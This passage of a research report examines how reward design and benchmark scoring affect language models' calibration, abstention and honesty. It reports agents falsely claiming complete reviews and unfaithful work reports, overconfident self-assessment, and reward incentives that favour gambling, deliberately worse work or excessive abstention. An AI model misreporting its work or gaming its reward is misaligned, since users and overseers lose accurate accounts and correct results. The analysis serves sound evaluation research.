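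The reward in this experiment is still right or wrong, so the choice of training questions accounts for part of the damage. The repair is limited because a model still earns 0 for saying "I don't know" to a solvable problem, even if it has no idea how to solve it. Training on the extra problems teaches a model to recognize defective questions, but gives it no reason to admit that a sound question is too hard for it.

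*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from larger models. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the question doesn't state the weight. Two reasoning models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, abstained 24 percent less often on average than the models they were built from. Both learned to reason by imitating text from other models, so this result doesn't directly test the effect of the reward.

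The Tülu 3 open models allow a more direct comparison because they include a saved version from each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell after the final stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. It also fell in the 70-billion-parameter version. Reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chain of thought but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

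### Three-way rewards

A developer can make abstention worthwhile by rewarding it more than an error. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. An answer with a chance $q$ of being right has an expected reward of $2q - 1$, so the model should answer when $q$ is above 50 percent and abstain when it is below.

Wei and colleagues compared this with a two-way reward that gave −1 for both errors and abstentions. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, with and without documents retrieved by a search system.

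| Model and condition | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | Two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, documents | Two-way | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | Two-way | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | Two-way | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
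| | Three-way | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Before this training, the models abstained on 8 to 16 percent of questions. The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention, and the three-way reward greatly increased it. For Llama with documents, the three-way reward reduced the error rate by 28.9 percentage points and the rate of correct answers by 7.8 points. The additional abstentions therefore replaced answers that would have been right only about a fifth of the time, well below the 50 percent above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

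*KARL* (2026) reports that three-way training can also make models collapse early into abstaining on everything. While a model is still weak, many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions, so abstaining has the higher advantage. Once every response in a group abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention work better, cutting errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

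A three-way reward also has its own cutoff. It gives the same reward for a correct answer at 51 percent confidence as at 99 percent, so it can't train a model to express different levels of confidence in the two cases. Damani and colleagues tried a version that gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. When they then made the model answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of the model trained with the combined reward.

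### Replications and larger models

Damani and colleagues repeated their HotpotQA experiment with two other models. In each cell below, the first number is the calibration error on HotpotQA and the second is the average on other tasks.

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.03 / 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
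| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.29 | 0.23 / 0.17 |

The combined reward still helped, though less for Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three models. The harm from right-or-wrong training on other tasks almost disappeared.

Ma and colleagues independently tested the combined reward on Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems. Across five tests, it reduced calibration error from 0.372 to 0.139, while accuracy fell from 57.4 to 56.5 percent. They argue that accuracy and calibration push an overconfident model's training in opposite directions, and cite a fall in accuracy from 40.0 to 32.8 percent on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and accuracy rose on three of the other four tests. On three programming tests, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. Ma and colleagues avoided most of these losses by applying the correctness reward only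 to the reasoning and answer, and a separate calibration reward only to the stated confidence.

The training algorithm can also cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict chance events with a log-score reward, which is strictly proper. GRPO still made the models highly overconfident, while two other training algorithms left them well calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, a step that Damani and colleagues had left out.

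Some evidence also suggests that reasoning itself improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones, and that ordinary models become better calibrated when examples prompt them to think slowly. This is compatible with the results for right-or-wrong rewards, because training can teach a model to reason at length, which gives it more chances to detect uncertainty even if the training does not reward expressing it.

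The argument about incentives applies to models of any size, because it depends only on the reward. The measured effects are harder to generalize to larger models, because the direct tests of the combined reward described here only go up to about eight billion parameters, and the results differed considerably even between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. The Tülu 3 comparison extends the evidence on abstention to 70 billion parameters.

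Frontier models differ in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100 percent. In one test condition, those answers averaged 98.5 percent confidence and were right 82.9 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition. GPT-5.6-sol's uniformly high confidence resembles that of the 7B model after right-or-wrong training, but comparing it with Fable 5 can't establish that the reward caused it, because the two companies' models differ in much more than their rewards.

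## Open-ended and agent work judged against a pass mark

Evaluators usually grade essays, research plans and long agent tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, because such work is rarely simply right or wrong. Many evaluators then count the work as a success only if its grade reaches a pass mark.

The grade often comes from a rubric, a list of things that good work should contain. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,000 tasks that require tools such as search engines and databases. One task is to find the abstract of a paper on advertising controls and details of a company's most engaging advertising campaign. A correct answer must contain five facts, and a judge model marks each as present (1), partly present (0.5) or missing (0). The grade is the average of these marks, and the pass mark is 0.75. An answer with four of the five facts scores 0.8 and passes, while one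 with three facts and part of a fourth scores 0.7 and fails.

In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use 10-point rubrics to grade a set of PhD-level research problems from OpenAI, and count a score of at least 7 as a success. They note that evaluators could instead report average points or choose a different pass mark. Software benchmarks usually set the mark at 100%, so a patch has to pass every required test.

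Errors in grading matter most near the pass mark. If a judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, work that deserves 0.65 will reach a mark of 0.7 about 31 percent of the time. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of using a model to grade open-ended work. Giving the model a single rubric worked best, and in several cases was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders. Judges can also be consistently too generous. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports that one automated judge gave an average grade of 0.83 where people gave 0.70.

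### How a pass mark rewards gambling

Suppose the pass mark is 0.7 and an agent can approach a task in four ways.

| Approach | Pass rate | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: always 0.65 | 0% | 0.65 |
| Gamble: 0.75 with chance 0.4, otherwise 0.1 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Adequate: always 0.70 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Ambitious: 1.0 with chance 0.8, otherwise 0 | 80% | 0.80 |

The safe approach never passes, so the gamble has a better pass rate even though its mean grade is little more than half as high. The incentive reverses when the safe approach scores above the mark. An agent that is sure of 0.70 can't raise its pass rate by doing better work, and any risk of falling below the mark lowers it, so adequate work has a better pass rate than a more ambitious approach that might fail.

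A pass mark makes sense if work below it is useless. A patch that fixes half of a bug may be useless to the person who reported it, and then gambling on a complete fix is better than taking the safe approach. But a research summary that scores 0.65 is probably almost as useful as one that scores 0.70, and the pass rate doesn't show that.

Moving the pass mark can change the gaps between models without changing their order much. Bandi and colleagues compared pass rates for 20 models at marks of 0.50 and 0.75, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.965. The best model's pass rate fell from 89.6 to 82.2 percent and the worst model's from 55.8 to 40.2 percent, so the gap between them grew from 34 to 42 percentage points.

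A high pass mark can also hide partial progress. On *iOSWorld*, the model Qwen3.5 passed 12.8 percent of tasks with basic phone controls and 24.8 percent with special tools for each app. Its average rubric score rose from 0.33 to 0.68. If the tasks it passed with the special tools had perfect scores, it must have met about 58 percent of the criteria on the tasks it failed with them.

In training, the cutoff can determine what a model learns. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The grade was the box's overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 1. Two models got a reward of 1 if the overlap reached a cutoff and 0 otherwise, and a third got the overlap itself as its reward. The table shows how often each model's boxes reached three levels of overlap.

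| Training reward | Overlap of at least 0.5 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass at 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Full grade | 78% | 63% | 39% |

The models trained with a cutoff often produced boxes that met it but much less often exceeded it. The comparison between the two cutoffs is the cleanest, because the model trained with the full grade also used a different training algorithm.

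### Text similarity cut at a threshold

An older way to grade an answer is to measure how closely its text matches a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Its usual version, the F1 score, combines the share of the reference and the share of the answer that this sequence covers. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" scores 0.67, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29. Both answers are correct, but a cutoff of 0.5 marks the second one wrong.

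Researchers who study uncertainty in language models often use such cutoffs to decide which answers were correct. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025), Santilli, Goliński and colleagues tested how much results depend on the way correctness is judged. They applied eight methods of estimating uncertainty to four models with about seven billion parameters each, on four sets of factual questions, and judged the answers with seven measures of correctness, including text similarity and judge models. For each combination, they calculated the chance that a method assigns less uncertainty to a random correct answer than to a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

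The ranking of the methods changed with the measure of correctness. Treating longer answers as more uncertain did about as well as real methods under the text-similarity measures but came last under the judge models.

To find out which measures to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers. The table shows how well three ROUGE-L cutoffs and a judge model agreed with each person, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Each cell gives the lowest and highest of the four scores.

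| Measure of correctness | All 450 answers | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.1 | 45–47 | 41–47 | 10–13 |
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.3 | 20–21 | 7–9 | 38–48 |
| ROUGE-L, cutoff 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge model | 80–85 | 68–84 | 70–100 |

Several earlier papers had used a cutoff of 0.5. In this test, its labels agreed with people's no better than chance, because nearly every answer got the same label. No single cutoff worked well everywhere, since 0.1 was better on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SimpleQA.

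Wrong labels don't necessarily change a ranking. Let $A$ be a method's true score, $a$ the share of "correct" labels that are right, and $b$ the share of "incorrect" labels that are right. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the method's uncertainty estimates, a formula from Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{expected measured score} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

Random errors therefore pull every method's score towards 0.5 but keep the methods in the same order, as long as $a + b$ is more than 1. Here, however, the errors depended on answer length. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong, and some of the methods assign more uncertainty to long answers, so those methods got credit for flagging correct answers as mistakes.

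The cutoff is only part of the problem, because the similarity score is itself biased against long answers. Santilli and colleagues recommend using judge models, after checking them against human labels on each new task.

### Agents that report success without checking

When an agent finishes a long task, its user often sees only a closing report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports are true. They gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to describe how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received even one line unique to it.

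By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. A judge model then checked whether the report disclosed the omission. The table shows the results for four of the models and overall.

| Model | Runs with every file read | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
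| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had read every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 percent, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to agent work in general.

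False reports are also common in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong place. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the rates may differ for company projects.

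*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users describe online, finds that agents misreported their own actions in 10.3 percent of cases. Because the sample includes only complaints, this figure does not measure how often agents misreport their actions across all their work.

### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each patch, without being able to run it, and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another version, the second agent had to look for bugs before estimating. The last column below gives the Brier score from using the model's actual success rate as the estimate for every patch.

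| Model | Actual success | Predicted success | Brier score | Brier score after bug search | Brier score for base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

All these predictions had worse Brier scores than 0.25, the score for predicting 50 percent every time. Searching for bugs helped, but the scores were still worse than 0.25. The standard predictions were also little better than chance at separating good patches from bad ones, so lowering them all by the same amount would improve calibration but wouldn't help a user decide which patches to check.

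Overconfidence affects what agents choose to do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models had a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each one. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of them and earned more, although it got no better at telling which ones it could complete. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

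In a separate test on longer tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Both studies tested only models that are now at least a year old.

### Whether pass-or-fail scoring is the cause

These studies measured what agents report and predict. None of them compared agents trained with pass-or-fail scoring to agents trained without it, so the claim that such scoring causes overclaiming is an inference.

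Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who can't check the work may rate a report lower when its writer admits a gap than when the writer claims it is complete. A pass mark would make that penalty much harsher for borderline work. If admitting a gap lowers the grade by 0.05, work that would have earned 0.90 still meets a pass mark of 0.7, but work that would have earned 0.72 fails.

Smyth and colleagues cite the closest thing to direct evidence, OpenAI's own explanation for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI attributed the claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

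*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) proposes another explanation. Its agent carried out business tasks in company software and almost always reported success, whether or not the solution was right. Faulty code produces an error message, but a poor business decision usually doesn't. Training on code may therefore lead an agent to treat a task as finished once its program runs.

None of these explanations requires a pass mark. An agent whose reward can take any value between 0 and 1 also gains from overclaiming if the grader accepts the false claim. If the score comes from tests that ignore the agent's report, it neither rewards nor penalizes honesty. A direct test of the pass mark's effect would train copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one copy for reaching the pass mark and another according to its full grade, and compare their reports.

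Yang and colleagues recommend scoring an agent's report separately from its work. An evaluator could compare an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same work. All three should get the same credit for the task, but different scores for reporting. The comparison needs the overcautious report because an agent could otherwise avoid false claims by saying very little.

### Scoring a predicted grade

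An agent can put part of its report into a number by predicting its own grade. Let $q$ be the predicted grade and $g$ the actual one, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the grades that the agent expects. The expected squared error is

$$E\big[(q-g)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (q-\mu)^2$$

As with other numerical forecasts scored by squared error, the best prediction is the mean, which here is the expected grade.

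Log loss also works with grades. The soft-label version treats a grade of 0.65 as 65 percent of a success and 35 percent of a failure:

$$-g\ln q - (1-g)\ln(1-q)$$

Its expected value depends on the grades only through their mean $\mu$, and the slope of that expected value in $q$ is $(q-\mu)/\big(q(1-q)\big)$. This slope is negative when $q$ is below $\mu$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the expected loss is again lowest when $q$ equals the expected grade.

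For the gamble in the first table, the honest prediction is 0.36, although the work never receives that grade. Neither score gives the agent a reason to reveal the spread of possible grades. A user who needs the chance of passing has to ask for it separately, and an evaluator can grade that answer with the ordinary Brier score.

### The variance trap

A developer might want to train an agent to do good work and to predict its grade honestly. For right-or-wrong answers, Damani and colleagues' combined reward does both. The obvious extension to graded work is

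$$R = g - (q-g)^2$$

The following derivation isn't from their paper, and it shows that this extension can favour worse work. With an honest prediction, $q = \mu$, and the expected reward is

$$E[R] = \mu - \sigma^2$$

When the grade can only be 0 or 1, the mean determines the variance, $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$, and the expected reward is $\mu^2$, which rises with the mean. When grades can also fall between 0 and 1, two approaches can have the same mean and very different variances. The agent then loses reward for unpredictable work, even if it states the uncertainty perfectly. For example, work that always gets a grade of 0.26 has a higher expected reward than work that gets 1 or 0 with equal chance, although the second has almost twice the mean grade.

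The repair is to replace the squared error with

$$g(1-q)^2 + (1-g)q^2$$

This is the average Brier score if the grade is treated as the chance of a success. It equals $(q-g)^2 + g(1-g)$, and the added term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the agent still does best to predict honestly. Subtracting it from the grade gives

$$R' = g - \big[g(1-q)^2 + (1-g)q^2\big] = 2gq - q^2$$

For any fixed prediction, this reward is linear in $g$, so the variance of $g$ no longer affects the expected reward, which is $\mu^2 - (q-\mu)^2$, or $\mu^2$ for an honest prediction. The table applies both rewards to the four approaches from before.

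| Approach | Mean grade | Grade minus squared error | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Gamble | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Adequate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Ambitious | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The first reward ranks the ambitious approach below the adequate and safe ones. The repaired reward ranks all four approaches by their mean grade.

The repair also removes an incentive to do worse on purpose. If an agent has already predicted 0.2, the first reward is 0.45 for work graded 0.7 but only 0.36 for perfect work, because perfect work makes the prediction less accurate. The repaired reward is 0.24 for work graded 0.7 and 0.36 for perfect work, and it always increases with the grade when the prediction is above zero.

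Soft-label log loss also avoids the variance trap because it depends only on the mean. But subtracting it from the grade with equal weight can reward a model for deliberately producing worthless work, just as the log score can reward deliberate errors on right-or-wrong questions.

A similar conflict arises when a client pays an expert for both advice and forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers an adviser paid for accurate predictions, who can gain by steering the client towards an action with a more predictable outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments lead an expert to recommend the best action and predict its result honestly.

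The repaired reward can still favor an approach with a lower mean grade if the agent sees how the work turned out before predicting the grade. Suppose an approach gets a grade of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the agent can tell which before it predicts. It predicts correctly each time, and its average reward is 0.5. The safe approach has a higher mean grade, 0.65, but an average reward of 0.42. Asking for the prediction before the work starts prevents this.

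A developer can also train the work on the grade alone and the prediction on the squared error alone, as Ma and colleagues did for right-or-wrong answers. The agent then has no reason to choose steadier work just to make its grade easier to predict.

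## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

The simplest way to fix a right-or-wrong test is to deduct points for wrong answers. The error penalty $L$ is the number of points a wrong answer loses when a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. Ordinary accuracy has $L = 0$, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

### When a model should answer

If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, its expected score is

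$$q - L(1-q)$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when this is positive, which happens when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore put the threshold for answering at 50, 75 and 90 percent. The table gives the expected score for answering.

| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | $L = 1$ | $L = 3$ | $L = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
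| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An evaluator can set the same threshold without negative scores by giving credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. The expected score for answering is $q$, so the model should answer when $q$ is above $t$. Kalai and colleagues point out that the two schemes are equivalent when $t = L/(1+L)$. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ turns 1, $t$ and 0 into 1, 0 and $-L$. They use the credit version in their experiment because its incentive is easier to see. If abstaining earns 75 percent of the credit for a right answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

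Under either scheme, a model that honestly says "I don't know" below the threshold gets the best expected score available to it.

### Chow's rule and exams with negative marking

The rule comes from pattern recognition. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow considered a machine that sorts inputs into classes, as a reader of printed characters does, and can reject an input that is too ambiguous. If each outcome has a cost $C$, the machine should reject an input when its best guess has a chance of error above

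$$\frac{C_{\text{reject}} - C_{\text{correct}}}{C_{\text{error}} - C_{\text{correct}}}$$

With losses of 0 for a rejection, −1 for a correct answer and $L$ for an error, this is $1/(1+L)$, which gives the same threshold as before.

Chow also showed that if such a machine's probabilities are right, its rejection rates determine its error rates. Suppose the threshold rises from 75 percent to slightly above it, and the machine rejects another 4 percent of all inputs. It would have classified about 75 percent of those inputs correctly, so its error rate must fall by about one percentage point. An evaluator can look for the same pattern in a language model. When the threshold rises from 50 to 75 percent, the model should stop answering only questions that it would get right 50 to 75 percent of the time. The preprint from OpenAI proposes a similar check called "behavioral calibration", which compares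 a model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

Exams for people have long used such penalties. OpenAI's preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests in the United States. Their thresholds are low, as three examples show.

| Exam | Right | Blank | Wrong | Threshold for answering | Chance of a blind guess |
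|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT before 2016 | 1 | 0 | −¼ | 20% | 20% |
| NEET | 4 | 0 | −1 | 20% | 25% |
| AMC 12 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 25% | 20% |

The old SAT penalty made a blind guess among five options worth zero on average, so a student who could rule out even one option gained on average by guessing. NEET questions have only four options, so a blind guess still gains a quarter of a mark on average. These penalties cancel some or all of the expected gain from blind guessing, but they don't deter a student who is 40 percent sure of an answer from giving it.

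The College Board stopped subtracting points for errors on AP exams in 2011 and on the SAT in 2016. For the SAT, it said it wanted students to give their best answer to every question. Negative marking also has a fairness problem, because a student's score depends on willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) studied Chile's national college entrance exam before and after it dropped the penalty. Women had skipped more questions than men, and the change reduced that gap by 70 percent.

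A language model can lose points in the same way if it is more cautious than the penalty warrants. With a penalty of 1, a model that abstains whenever it is less than 90 percent sure gives up an expected 0.6 points on every question where it has an 80 percent chance of being right. Students can read the marking scheme in the exam instructions, but models have usually not been told about the error penalties that benchmarks apply when computing scores.

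### The open-rubric experiment

An open rubric is a question that includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces false answers. They used the full SimpleQA test and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The method is a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. When the open rubric set no penalty, abstaining had no benefit, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

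Each table cell shows the score without the check, then the score with it. The first two columns come from the same responses to the ordinary question, scored once for accuracy and once with a hidden penalty of 1.

| Model | Ordinary question, accuracy | Ordinary question, $L = 1$ | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
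| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy but raised every open-rubric score, so a developer who looked at the open-rubric scores would adopt it.

The difference between the first two columns is the error rate. Without the check, GPT-5 answered 49 percent of the ordinary questions correctly and 44 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 7 percent. With it, the figures were 42, 14 and 44 percent. The check therefore reduced wrong answers by about 30 percentage points and correct answers by 7. Only about a fifth of the answers it withheld would have been right. For Gemini 3 Pro the share was about a third, the highest of the four models.

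The check improves scores at $L = 1$ because wrong answers are penalized. The model doesn't need to be told about the penalty, since the scores in the second column also rise for all four models. A penalty of a little over half a point would have been enough. Telling the model the scoring rule matters in the third column, because a model that knows errors aren't penalized can stop abstaining. But there the model follows a different procedure, choosing between two answers, and the gains are only one or two percentage points. The check also uses three calls to the model for each question, and the experiment doesn't adjust for the extra calls.

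Without the check, the models did score better when they were told about the penalty. GPT-5's score at $L = 1$ rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, the models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher.

The four models did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero without the check, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. A score below zero means that the share of right answers, among the questions a model answered, was below the threshold. At $L = 3$, fewer than 75 percent of each model's answers were right, although under the instructions any answer with less than a 75 percent chance of being right would lower the expected score.

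The consistency check improved the scores at these penalties too, but agreement between two answers is not strong evidence that they are right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. On the ordinary questions, the answers that passed the check were right 87 percent of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, 75 percent for GPT-5, 71 percent for Grok 4 and 63 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. None of these figures reaches the 90 percent that a penalty of 9 requires.

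High penalties also magnify the effect of grading mistakes. Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but the grader wrongly rejects 3 percent of its answers. Its measured accuracy is 97 percent, but its score with a penalty of $L = 9$ is $0.97 - 0.27 = 0.70$. If the grader rejects more than 10 percent, the model scores below zero. An evaluator who uses a penalty this high therefore needs very accurate grading.

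### Benchmarks that subtract points for errors

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent factual test with an error penalty. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Its main score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, which sets $L = 1$, so a model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. Partly correct answers and abstentions earn 0.

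The prompt includes only part of the rubric. It states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so it doesn't determine whether a model should answer at 60 percent confidence or only at 90.

The launch paper covers 36 models and predates the Gemini 3 Pro result that The Decoder reported. Only three models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could use a penalty of 0.5. But if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, nearly all of the models deserved to rank below that program. No model came close to always abstaining, since even the most cautious attempted 42 percent of the questions and every other model attempted at least 65 percent.

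The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks first. The next table scores the same launch answers from three models under different penalties. The error rates used come from each model's published accuracy and either its hallucination rate or its net score.

| Model | No penalty | $L = 0.5$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 20 | 5 | −58 |
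| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 5 | −6 | −50 |

GPT-5 has the highest accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus scores highest when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.5 or 1, and the much less knowledgeable Claude 4.5 Haiku scores highest when the penalty is 3.

Scores are now far higher, even though version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, omits those that had become too easy for models. Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67 for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting. The model's answers would score higher than abstaining on every question at any penalty up to about 6.6. At a penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −29, although the model might abstain more if it were told the penalty.

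A model can lead on net score without being cautious. *Behold Mythos!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the earlier Claude Fable 5 topped the original benchmark but ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers on questions it didn't answer correctly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 tends to answer even when uncertain and has a hallucination rate of 50 percent. A model that knows most of the answers has few chances to be wrong, so its net score can be high even if it guesses on much of the rest.

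Anthropic's own net score uses the same penalty, and it fell slightly from Mythos 5 to the less cautious Mythos 5.1. Errors must therefore have increased slightly more than correct answers, which is what would happen if the extra answers had just under a 50 percent chance of being right. Such answers hardly affect the score at a penalty of 1, so the score reveals little near its threshold. At a penalty of 3, each would lower the score by about a point on average.

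Some agent benchmarks cancel credit instead of subtracting points. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This discourages an agent from inventing facts when its work would otherwise earn credit, but not when it is likely to fail anyway, because the score can't fall below zero.

AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on office software, awards the share of objectives completed but gives 0 if the agent breaks a guardrail, such as a ban on changing a particular record. According to Artificial Analysis, simple programs check the final state of each task. The effective penalty grows with the work already done, and an agent that has met no objectives has no score to lose. An agent that has met 60 percent of the objectives should attempt the rest only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of finishing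 them without breaking a guardrail, assuming that it will either finish them all or break one.

### From one penalty to a full scoring rule

A single penalty tests a model's confidence at only one threshold. Suppose a model has a 55 percent chance of being right on each question in half of a test and a 95 percent chance on each question in the other half. At $L = 1$ it should answer every question, for an average score of 0.50. A second model has the same accuracy on each half but can't distinguish the halves, so it is 75 percent confident in every answer. It also answers every question and gets the same score. At $L = 9$ the first model answers only the 95 percent half and averages 0.25 over the whole test, while the second abstains on every question and scores 0.

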